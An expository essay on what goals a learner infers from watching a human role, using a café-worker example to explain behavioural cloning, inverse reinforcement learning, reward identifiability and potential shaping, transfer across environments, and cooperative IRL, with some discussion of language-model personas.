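# What goals an agent infers from watching a human role and then playing it

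## What learning a role by watching involves

A role is a position in a social activity, such as shopkeeper, customer, nurse or referee, that comes with expected behaviour and does something for other people. People learn many roles by watching those who already hold them, and machine-learning researchers train robots and language models in a similar way, on records of what people did or wrote. The learner is the one who watches and later acts, and the demonstrator is the one it watches. The demonstrator's behaviour reflects both their own aims and the role's purpose within the activity. A learner might pick up the behaviour, the aims or the purpose, and which of these it picks up matters once it has to fill a role itself.

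For example, a learner might spend a month watching one café worker on the morning shift. The worker greets customers, takes orders, asks whether they want anything else, steams milk, gives change and wipes the counter. The learner then has to take the role of the worker, a customer or the manager.

An agent that has watched a café worker may have learned the form of the role, which is her motions and phrases in their usual order. It may have learned her private aim of earning her wages and having an easy shift. It may have learned the purpose of the job, which is to give customers what they ordered and keep the café solvent. Or it may have formed a picture of a whole person who is cheerful, patient and careless with money, and taken on that character.

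| What the learner took from the month | As the worker | As a customer | As the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her motions and phrases | Serves well on an ordinary morning; stalls when the card reader fails, because it never saw that happen | Asks the person behind the counter what they would like | Steams milk while the rota stays empty |
| Her private aim: wages, an easy shift | Serves well under the manager's eye; near the end of the shift, says the blender is broken | Buys the cheapest drink and leaves the tray on the table | Shortens the opening hours and raises its own pay |
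| The role's purpose: customers served, café solvent | Takes cash when the card reader fails | Lets the queue go first and buys the cake with the best margin | Puts a second person on for the morning rush |
| Her character: cheerful, patient, careless with money | Serves warmly and miscounts the change | Chats, waits without fuss, never checks the bill | Forgives lateness and loses track of the accounts |

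These are pure types, and a real learner could well be a mixture. A learner that took over the worker's purpose of keeping the café solvent makes a good manager but an odd customer, because customers go to a café to buy something they want. "Learning the purpose" is therefore ambiguous. A learner might adopt the worker's purpose as its own goal and pursue it everywhere, or it might understand how the café works as a whole, with a different purpose for each position. Only a learner with that wider understanding would order what it liked when playing the customer.

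### Purpose and motive

The encyclopedia article *Role Theory* traces sociologists' vocabulary of roles to the early 1930s, when the anthropologist Ralph Linton, the philosopher George Herbert Mead and the psychologist Jacob Moreno separately began comparing social life to the theatre. Role theorists still disagree about whether "role" means a position, the behaviour that goes with it or people's expectations about that behaviour. The functionalists, an influential school, held that stable patterns of behaviour persist because they serve a function in the social system and because its members share expectations about how to act.

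A role's function can differ from its holder's motive. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the sociologist Merton (1957) criticized colleagues for confusing the two and insisted that "the motive and the function vary independently". In his best-known example, the Hopi rain ceremony, participants mean to bring rain. The ceremony does not do so, but it gathers a scattered group for a common activity, which may strengthen the group's identity. Merton cared most about functions that nobody intends or notices. The purpose of café work is less hidden, since the owner intends it and the worker could state it, but her motive can still differ from it. She can keep customers fed while caring only about her wages, and a colleague who loved feeding people could put the café out of business by giving away too much food.

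Functionalism has drawn heavy criticism since the 1950s. *Role Theory* lists the objection that persistent behaviour may not serve any function, which matters directly for learners. Suppose the worker taps the milk jug twice before she pours. The taps may settle the foam, or they may be a habit from her last job. The learner can't tell which, even after seeing them every morning for a month.

### Copying actions or inferring goals

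Machine learning also distinguishes form from goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, while a reward function expresses a goal by assigning numerical scores to situations and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents two main approaches to learning from demonstrations, which are to learn a policy directly or to learn a reward function first.

Behavioural cloning, the direct approach, trains a learner to predict and repeat the demonstrator's actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the training data as pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the average of log π(*a* | *s*), so that the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. For the café, one pair might be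 "customer asks for a latte" and "reach for the milk". The calculation does not represent her reason for reaching for it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs the other way. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as finding the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour. A common form for that function is a weighted sum:

R(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*, *a*) + …

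Each φ measures one feature of the situation, and the weights *w* set how much each feature counts. For example, φ₁ could be the number of customers served and φ₂ the minutes a worker spends off her feet. A reward function for the role's purpose would put its weight on φ₁, while one for the worker's private aim would put considerable weight on φ₂. The learner tries to infer the weights from her behaviour, though many different reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour. It then finds its own policy that scores well on the reward function it inferred.

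*Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (Verma and Rao, 2005) describes a simulated agent that inferred a teacher's goal instead of copying the teacher's actions. The agent first explored a 7-by-7 maze until it had learned how its moves worked and how to reach each of three possible goals. It then received noisy observations of a teacher who made a detour and stopped before reaching the goal. The agent calculated the probability of each goal, chose the most likely one and went there without the detour. A behavioural cloner would probably have copied the detour. However, the agent had a large advantage over someone watching a café worker, because it started with a list of three possible goals and the observer has no such list of the worker's aims.

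Arora and Doshi give another reason to prefer a reward function, which they credit to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, whereas the reward function often remains valid and only needs to be extended to cover the new situations. For example, the learner can still use the worker's reward function if the café moves to a new building. But if the learner becomes a customer, the appropriate goal changes, and the worker's reward function will lead it to competently do the wrong thing.

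A learner can also infer a goal without pursuing it. In one application from the same survey, designers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then trained a helicopter controller to satisfy those preferences. In another, a learner must accurately infer the preferences and route of guards on patrol, but its own goal is to slip past the guards.

### Three changes of position

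Discussions of learners and roles often run together three situations that call for different evidence.

In the simplest case, the learner watches a role and then plays that same role. For example, it might watch a worker from the corner for a month and then take over the worker's job. It now has to act, including in situations the demonstrator never met, such as a broken card reader.

In a different case, the learner has practised one role and moves to the complementary role, the other side of the same activity. For example, after a year working behind a café counter, it might sit down as a customer. It has never ordered a coffee, but it has seen thousands of people do so while serving them. Mead thought that social exchange teaches people the other side. In *Mind, Self, and Society* he observed that a child at play who is ready to pay out money already feels the attitude of the person receiving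 it. He contrasted simple play, in which a child takes up one role after another, with an organised game such as baseball, in which each player has to hold the attitudes of all the others to make a single move.

Work by the computer scientist Schank gives a reason to expect more trouble than that. In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), he proposed that people store familiar situations as scripts, fixed sequences of actions, each written from one player's point of view. His restaurant script includes a waitress, a chef and a cashier, but the steps and the reason for them (to become less hungry) are the customer's. The later version that Bower et al. (1979) adapted adds an owner, but its starting conditions are still that the customer is hungry and has money. Someone who knows only this script knows very little about how to be a waitress. Schank contrasted scripts with plans, which begin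 from a goal and work out the steps, so a learner with a plan could improvise when a script didn't cover the situation. Mead and Schank disagree, but both were theorising, so it remains open how well actual learners switch roles.

In the remaining situation, an agent is trained in one role and then placed in an unrelated one. This would happen if the café worker became a football referee. None of the steps she learned would apply, and she would not have spent a year watching referees. She could still bring whatever was never specific to coffee, such as her turns of phrase, her character, or a broad aim like keeping people happy. If she tried to keep both teams happy, that would be an example of carry-over, the pursuit of an old role's goal or habits after a role switch. *The Role and the Person*, an article in social psychology, describes something similar in people. It considers a person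 merged with a role when they fail to compartmentalize it, resist giving it up even for a more advantageous one, and acquire the attitudes that suit it.

Success in one of these situations is weak evidence of success in the others. A learner that does well as a customer may be relying on its experience of serving thousands of customers, which will not help it on the football pitch.

### Reading about many roles and practising one

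Language models fit this scheme, except that their training comes in stages. Sun and van der Schaar describe a language model as a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The text comes with no reward function. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so by the definition above it is a behavioural cloner of everyone who wrote that text. Those writers include novelists, baristas and customers with complaints, and people who write staff manuals, so the model learns about the café from the viewpoints of people in many different roles.

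A model can learn a good deal about goals through cloning, even though cloning contains no explicit goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that accurate prediction requires this. They give the example of a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a base model has to represent what each of them wants. Researchers use "persona" for a character of this kind that a model can simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, while the speaker's behaviour varies with the situation.

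Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character, the Assistant, and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists methods that include training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training against a written specification. These adjustments aim at the Assistant's side of the conversation, so the model has read about both roles but practices only one.

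What those shifts add is disputed. Under the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines a character that the base model could already simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the hypothesis that this character is a composite of fragments from many speakers and carries those speakers' values. Either way, an assistant model that plays a customer is switching from the side it has practised to the complementary one, whereas a base model has no practised side to carry over.

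### Why correct behaviour settles so little

Suppose the worker hands a customer the right change. She may be following the routine, protecting her wages, or doing what the job is for, or she may simply be honest. An observation changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Correct change is almost certain under all four explanations, so the ratio is near one and the odds barely change, and seeing her do the same on other mornings adds little. The same problem faces anyone trying to find out what the learner has learned from watching her.

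Social psychologists have studied how human observers handle this. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* describes as classic a 1961 finding by Jones, Davis and Gergen that observers learn more about a person from behaviour that departs from a role than from behaviour that conforms to it. The finding is not secure, since Colomy and Rhoades, in *Role Performance and Person Perception*, report an experiment in which neither kind of behaviour was consistently more informative. Conforming behaviour can also be revealing when the role leaves room for choice, which makes the conflict less troubling. For example, a worker who remakes a drink that nobody complained about is still doing her job, but wanting an easy shift does not readily explain her choice.

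A role switch creates such moments more reliably, provided the explanations predict different behavior in the new role. Moving the learner to the counter of another café would achieve little, since all four types in the table would still make coffee. Promoting the learner to manager would distinguish one that wants an easy shift from one that wants the café to survive.

Even then, the result needs interpreting. If the learner, now a customer, asks the barista what she would like, the phrase could be a leftover habit, or the learner could still be trying to serve. One test is to make the question fail and see what the learner does next. If the barista replies that she works there and the learner then orders a coffee, the phrase was probably habit. If the learner gets up and fetches her a coffee, it has kept the old goal and found another way to pursue it. That would be misgeneralization, which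 is competent behaviour in a new situation that serves a different goal from the intended one. If the learner sits in silence, it has shown only that it doesn't know how to be a customer.

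## How far behaviour reveals the goal behind it

With inverse reinforcement learning, we can ask precisely which goals fit the café worker's behaviour and what further observations would rule some of them out. Behaviour in one setting is a good guide to how to act in that setting, but a much poorer guide to how someone with the same goal would act elsewhere.

### A model of the demonstrator

IRL researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, probabilities for the starting state, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition function. The transition function, or the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after someone takes action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later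 rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later is worth 9 now. The total value of a course of events is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on.

An IRL algorithm also has to assume something about how a goal produces behaviour. Assuming that the demonstrator always takes the best available action ignores the mistakes people make and doesn't rule out absurd answers. For example, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

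Many algorithms therefore use the maximum-entropy model, which describes a nearly optimal demonstrator. Entropy measures how evenly someone spreads her choices. It is zero if she always does the same thing and highest if she picks every action equally often. In this model she maximises her expected reward plus a bonus, at each step, of α times the entropy of her choice. Her policy is then

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(*s*, *b*)/α)

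where Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and carrying on in the same nearly optimal way. Better actions are more likely, and a small α makes her more consistent. If serving a customer is worth 1 more than waiting and α is 0.5, she serves about 88% of the time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the model with the example of a traveller who takes a slower direct train because the faster route has connections she might miss.

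An observer can tell how strongly a worker prefers serving to waiting from how often she lapses and waits, but if she never waits, the observer learns only that she prefers serving. Skalse and Abate prove that perfectly optimal behaviour is compatible with more reward functions than maximum-entropy behaviour is.

### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose the observer knows the worker's policy exactly, and also knows the dynamics of the café. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier theorem that describes everything the observer still doesn't know. Pick any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Then the reward

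r(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

makes π the maximum-entropy policy, where T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability of moving to *s*′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. There is one free number for every state, so a model of the café with 50 states leaves 50 free numbers even after unlimited observation.

Take two of these rewards, built from the numbers *v*₁ and *v*₂. The logarithms are the same and cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. If Φ(*s*) stands for *v*₁(*s*) − *v*₂(*s*), what remains is γ times the expected value of Φ(*s*′), minus Φ(*s*). Ng, Harada and Russell had studied this kind of change in 1999 under the name potential shaping:

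R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

To see why shaping leaves the policy unchanged, add up the extra terms along a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) cancels −γΦ(*s*₁), γ²Φ(*s*₂) cancels −γ²Φ(*s*₂), and so on. After *n* steps only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Shaping therefore changes the total by −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the demonstrator started, so the ranking of her options stays the same.

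The same argument works from any later state. Shaping lowers Q(*s*, *a*) by Φ(*s*) for every action, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the policy formula by the same factor, so the probability of every action, including lapses, stays the same.

### Serving for its own sake or for the tip

Suppose the worker stands at the counter and can either serve or wait. Serving gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, in which a satisfied customer is about to leave. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to state Y, in which the customer is about to leave without a coffee. There are no later rewards, and γ is 0.9. Serving is therefore worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.

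Now shape this reward with Φ(X) = −10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serve, which leads to X | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −8 |
| Wait, which leads to Y | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Leave X | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 |

Under the shaped reward, serving gives a reward of −8 immediately and 10 one step later, so it is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, as before. The true reward could belong to a worker who mildly enjoys serving people, and the shaped one to a worker who dislikes it but puts up with it for the tip. Both behave identically at this counter, so no amount of watching them there would reveal which is which.

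Suppose the learner has settled on the shaped reward, with −8 for serving and 0 for waiting, and moves to a café where serving leads to Y instead of X, perhaps because customers there never tip. Serving is now worth −8 and waiting is still worth 0, so the learner does not serve, even though serving would still be worth 1 under the true reward.

The learner went wrong by treating −8 as the reward for serving, wherever serving leads. If it had kept the full shaping formula and recalculated the reward for the new destination, it would have got 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 and carried on serving. Potential shaping that includes the next state is harmless under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate explain that a reward written only in terms of states and actions averages over the next state, so it matches the original under only one transition function. In practice, including the next state doesn't help the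 learner, because it never saw serving lead to Y and its observations are compatible with any reward for that event.

A difference in patience causes a similar problem. If the learner uses the shaped reward in the original café but has a discount factor of 0.5, serving is worth −8 + 0.5 × 10 = −3, so it refuses to serve. It would refuse at any discount factor below 0.8, while the true reward favours serving at any discount factor.

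A new role changes what actions lead to in this way. When the worker puts a coffee on the counter, somebody picks it up and pays, but when a customer puts one there, somebody clears it away. A learner whose reward for putting cups on the counter includes the payment will still value the action as a customer, when no payment follows. Changing roles can also change which actions are available, since customers cannot open the till. The theorems on transfer mostly assume that the states and actions stay the same, so they describe a simpler problem than changing roles.

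### How far an inferred reward transfers

A learner that stays in the environment where it watched the demonstrator doesn't need to know which of the rewards that fit her behaviour is hers, provided she really follows the maximum-entropy model. Skalse and Abate show that all of these rewards then rank policies in the same order in that environment. A learner that takes over her job in the same café can therefore use any of them and do well.

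Their result for new environments is much less favourable. After any change in dynamics, however small and even if it affects only one state, some pairs of rewards that fit the same behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the distance measure allows. They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward might give 1 for all three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, so the agent's behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, it would go right under the first reward. Under the second it would go left, if the values for moving left are the same numbers with opposite signs.

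Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour are more hopeful about small changes in dynamics. They prove that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers, with some error, to dynamics close enough to the expert's. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the two pairs of researchers measure error differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the rewards can be and measure how much true reward the learner loses. Skalse and Abate set no such limit, and they rescale rewards before comparing them, so a weak preference counts as much as a strong one.

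The café example shows why the size of Φ matters. Suppose serving leads to Y with a small probability *p* and to X otherwise. Under the shaped reward, serving is worth −8 + 9 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − 9*p*, so the learner keeps serving until more than one customer in nine fails to tip. If Φ(X) had been −1,000, serving would be worth 1 − 900*p*, and the learner would stop once more than one customer in 900 failed to tip. With no limit on Φ, no change is small enough to be safe. A learner that makes modest assumptions about how much people care about things can therefore move to a similar café fairly safely, but moving to the other side of the counter is not a small change.

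### Watching in more than one setting

One remedy is to watch someone with the same goal in a different environment. Suppose the learner lets Φ(X) be an unknown number *c* in the example, with Φ still 0 elsewhere. Its inferred reward for serving is then 1 + 0.9*c*. In the original café, every value of *c* predicts the same behaviour. In the café without tips, each value predicts that serving is worth 1 + 0.9*c* more than waiting. If the learner watches the same worker there and sees from her choices that serving is still worth 1 more than waiting to her, *c* must be 0.

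Rolland and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics or with different discount factors, and the observer knows both policies. The formula for rewards that fit a policy must give the same reward for both experts, each with their own numbers *v*. For *N* states, this gives linear equations in 2*N* unknowns. The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2*N* − 1, which leaves one number undetermined. That number sets the constant, and adding the same constant to every reward never changes a choice.

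The researchers tried the test on a grid of 100 cells. The agent moved to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in the other. The policies of two experts, one in each environment, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. So were the policies of two experts with different discount factors in a single environment.

The method fails when the environment contains something that changes on its own, such as the weather or customer demand. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is then enough to identify the reward. The worker may love rainy mornings, but if she can't make it rain, her feelings about rain add the same amount to the value of all her options, so they don't affect her choices.

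For many purposes this does not matter. The same researchers had an agent learn from experts on a grid with gusts of wind. Experts in four different wind patterns were not enough to identify the reward, but any reward that fitted them produced optimal behaviour under other wind patterns. By the researchers' test for this kind of transfer, a learner knows enough to act in a new environment if watching another expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

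A preference that had no effect on behaviour can start to matter after a role switch, because the new role may control something the old one didn't. A café worker may have no influence over how many people come in, but a manager can attract more by advertising or staying open later. Whether the worker wanted a busy café or a quiet one never affected her choices behind the counter, but it is one of the main things a learner would need to know to run the café according to her preferences.

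#### Limited demonstrations

The rank test also assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Real observers see only a finite number of actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much this matters with a small example. It has a good state, a bad state and two actions. In one environment, chance alone decides the next state. In the other, one action in one of the states has a very slight effect. The pair passes the rank test however slight the effect is. Yet both experts are almost exactly optimal under the true reward with its sign reversed, because their actions hardly affect the next state. A learner with limited data could therefore settle on the reversed reward. If it then moved to an environment where its actions did control the state, it would head for the bad one.

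In place of a yes-or-no test they measure the angle between two environments. Each environment hides a certain set of changes to the reward, which one can picture as a flat surface. If two surfaces are almost parallel, a reward can slide a long way along one while staying close to the other, so small errors in the data allow large errors in the reward. For two experts, the loss after moving to any new environment is at most

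ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where ε̂ is how far the experts fall short of optimal under the inferred reward, θ is the relevant angle, and η and σ depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid where the wind blew north for one expert and east for the other. They then moved the learner to a grid with a south wind, and to a windless one where each movement command did what a different command used to do. The inferred reward transferred better when the experts' winds were stronger, because stronger winds made their situations more different. The constants in the bound are large, so it guarantees little unless the experts look almost optimal under the inferred reward. But the bound covers the worst case, and typical results may be much better.

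#### Choosing what to watch

If different settings reveal different parts of a goal, a learner could save time by choosing where to watch. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes this choice. It first collects expert demonstrations in every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then collects more wherever they would reveal the most about what is still uncertain. The error across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and after the first phase the rate does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside that set, the error bound also includes a term for any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations in the available environments cannot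 reduce that term.

The researchers compared methods on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 environments it had never seen. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Training environments evenly varied | Training environments unevenly varied |
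|---|---|---|
| IRL, most informative environment each time, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows matter most for a learner that has seen only one role. After watching in a single environment, a learner that inferred a reward did worse than one that simply copied, even though an inferred reward should survive a change of environment better than copied behaviour. Inferring a goal helped only when the learner had seen that goal pursued in several settings. The test environments kept the same states and actions, so copying was still possible, which it often isn't after a role switch.

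In another experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes. Without the first phase, it needed only 20 demonstrations to match a learner that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. It often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. In these, the expert couldn't reach any goal and wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other cells. Similarly, a café worker might clean the tables, chat to customers or sit down with her phone when the coffee machine is broken, and her choice would reveal preferences that we wouldn't see on a hundred ordinary mornings.

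### Separating what people want from how they fail

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns goals into actions, apart from some random lapses. But people also make systematic mistakes. If a worker always taps the milk jug twice, for example, an algorithm that treats all mistakes as random will infer that she values the taps. Skalse and Abate find that the maximum-entropy model is robust to a wrong guess about how random the demonstrator is, but that even a slightly wrong guess about her discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

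An observer who tries to learn the worker's goals and failings together cannot separate them from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that includes all her biases and turns any reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So even an observer who knew exactly what the worker would do in every situation could still attribute any goal to her.

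| Planner | Reward function | What the worker would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly sensible, with ordinary human biases | Ordinary human wants | An ordinary person |
| Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | A creature of habit who wants nothing |
| Takes whatever pays most right now | 1 for exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Someone who wants to do precisely what she does, jug taps included |
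| Takes whatever pays least right now | −1 for exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Someone who hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |
| The ordinary planner in reverse | The opposite of ordinary human wants | Someone who wants to fail and is bad at failing |

Observing behaviour in more environments does not help here, because all five descriptions can predict the same behaviour in every environment. This makes the problem harder than potential shaping, which a well-chosen second environment can resolve.

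Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler description, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The strange descriptions in the middle of the table need little more than the policy itself. The ordinary one also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, for example that tapping the jug is a habit but paying more for good chocolate is a preference. The reversed description is about as long as the ordinary one.

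This argument is less secure than the proof that any reward can fit. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claims about simplicity as semi-formal. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour works by giving her ordinary wants and limitations, in which case the ordinary description would add almost no length. One could also object that reversing both the planner and the reward adds two steps that cancel out, and that a preference for simplicity normally removes such steps. But the choice between a person's goals and their exact opposite would then depend on a few symbols of program length, which seems a weak basis for acting on her behalf.

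The more convincing reply accepts the proof and adds assumptions about people. Philosophers had faced a similar problem long before. David Lewis wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from facts about them, and according to Elliott (2021), he held from the beginning that this required substantive constraints on what people believe and desire. An observer might assume that people generally want food, money and rest, and that they do not systematically work against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are necessary. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that humans already share many of these assumptions.

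A learner needs these assumptions only for some purposes. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes attributing goals to someone to predict her behaviour from attributing them to find out what she wants and satisfy it. Any description in the table is enough to predict the worker's next move at the counter, but the learner has to choose between them to run a café the way she would want.

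### What a single role leaves to prior assumptions

A learner that has watched a person play one role in one place has good grounds for playing that role there. In any other role, its behaviour depends largely on which reward it happened to choose from those that fit its observations. Watching for another month would give it a more exact picture of the person's policy but wouldn't rule out any of the rewards that fit that policy.

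Conditions in a café do change over a month, however, because the card reader fails, the manager goes on holiday and some customers never tip. Rolland and colleagues note that observing one expert in a changing environment can replace observing several experts, as long as her goal stays fixed and she adapts to the changes. An observer who pays attention to these changes could therefore learn more than the single-environment theorems suggest. Watching several workers is riskier, because the method assumes that they all share a reward. If one works for tips and another enjoys being around people, a single reward fitted to both may not describe either worker's goal.

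Prior assumptions can also supply much of the information that extra environments would. In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Two experts were not enough to identify the firm's reward. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they recovered it exactly. But this depended on choosing the right quantities. A learner whose list for the café worker included served customers but not tips could become certain of the wrong goal.

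A general preference for simple rewards is a less demanding assumption. Skalse and Abate's results on transfer cover the worst case, which they say may rarely arise if true goals tend to be simple and the learner favours simple ones. In the café example, a learner that prefers rewards with few non-zero entries will reject the version with −8 for serving and 10 for the tip in favour of the true reward, which has only one non-zero entry.

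However, setting Φ(X) to −10/9 instead of −10 gives a reward of about 1.11 for the tip and 0 for everything else, including serving. This reward also has a single non-zero entry, and it predicts exactly the same behaviour at the counter, so the learner can't choose between the two by preferring the simpler one. Yet one describes a worker who cares about serving customers and the other a worker who cares only about being tipped, which is close to the difference between the purpose of her role and a private motive for filling it. To tell them apart, the learner would need to see her serve people who never tip, or already know something about café workers, perhaps from reading what they have written about why they do the job.

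## Whose goal the learner takes on

Suppose the learner watches Ann buy a coffee at the café every morning and correctly infers that she wants coffee. It could then try to get coffee for Ann, or it could start wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises this problem, noting that a robot can use IRL to learn that people want coffee in the morning, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

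Ann's goal, "that I have coffee", is agent-relative, meaning it refers to whoever holds it. If the learner adopts the goal in those words, "I" refers to the learner, so the learner wants coffee for itself instead of for Ann. Goals that mention nobody avoid this problem. The designers who inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences about features of flight could give them to a controller unchanged, because a steady hover is the same whoever is flying.

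### Four goals that fit the same mornings

Let *c*(*x*, *s*) equal 1 if person *x* has coffee in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise. Ann's mornings fit at least four goals:

- Ann has coffee: *c*(Ann, *s*)
- I have coffee: *c*(me, *s*)
- Whoever holds the customer's role has coffee: *c*(customer, *s*)
- Everyone in the activity gets what they came for: 1 if they all have, 0 otherwise

Suppose Ann was the only customer on those mornings, and the worker came only to be paid, which happened before Ann got her cup. If "me" means Ann, all four formulas then give the same number in every situation the learner saw. A learner that knew Ann's reward exactly would therefore still have to choose among them, whereas the ambiguity from potential shaping involves rewards with different numbers. The four goals give different numbers when the learner takes a role itself.

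| Goal the learner adopted | Works at the counter; Ann orders coffee | Works at the counter; Ben orders tea | Comes in as a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has coffee | Makes Ann's coffee | Ignores Ben and makes a coffee for Ann | Buys a coffee and takes it to Ann |
| I have coffee | Makes a coffee and drinks it | Makes a coffee and drinks it | Buys a coffee and drinks it |
| Whoever is the customer has coffee | Makes Ann's coffee | Gives Ben a coffee | Buys a coffee and drinks it |
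| Everyone gets what they came for | Makes Ann's coffee and takes her money | Makes Ben's tea and takes his money | Orders whatever it came for and pays |

Serving Ann distinguishes only the learner that wants coffee for itself from the others. Becoming a customer doesn't distinguish "I have coffee" from "whoever is the customer has coffee", because the learner is now the customer. Ben's order distinguishes all four goals, but it requires both a new role for the learner and a customer who wants something different.

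Watching Ann in another role would help the learner find out which goal she has. If she takes a shift behind the counter and keeps pouring coffee for herself, she probably doesn't care whether customers in general have any. But knowing her goal wouldn't settle which goal the learner should adopt, because that isn't a fact about Ann. The learner's designer has to choose that goal, or the training method will determine it by accident.

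### A shared reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose the human's side. Their robot has one fixed objective, which is to maximise the human's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is. They call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and define it as a game between a human and a robot:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value of θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees the actual one.
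2. Both players see the current situation *s*, and each chooses an action, *a*ᴴ for the human and *a*ᴿ for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The robot's choices can depend on past situations and actions but not on past rewards, so it can't work out θ from its score.
4. Each player sees what the other did, and the robot updates its belief about θ.
5. The next situation depends on both actions, and play continues from step 2.

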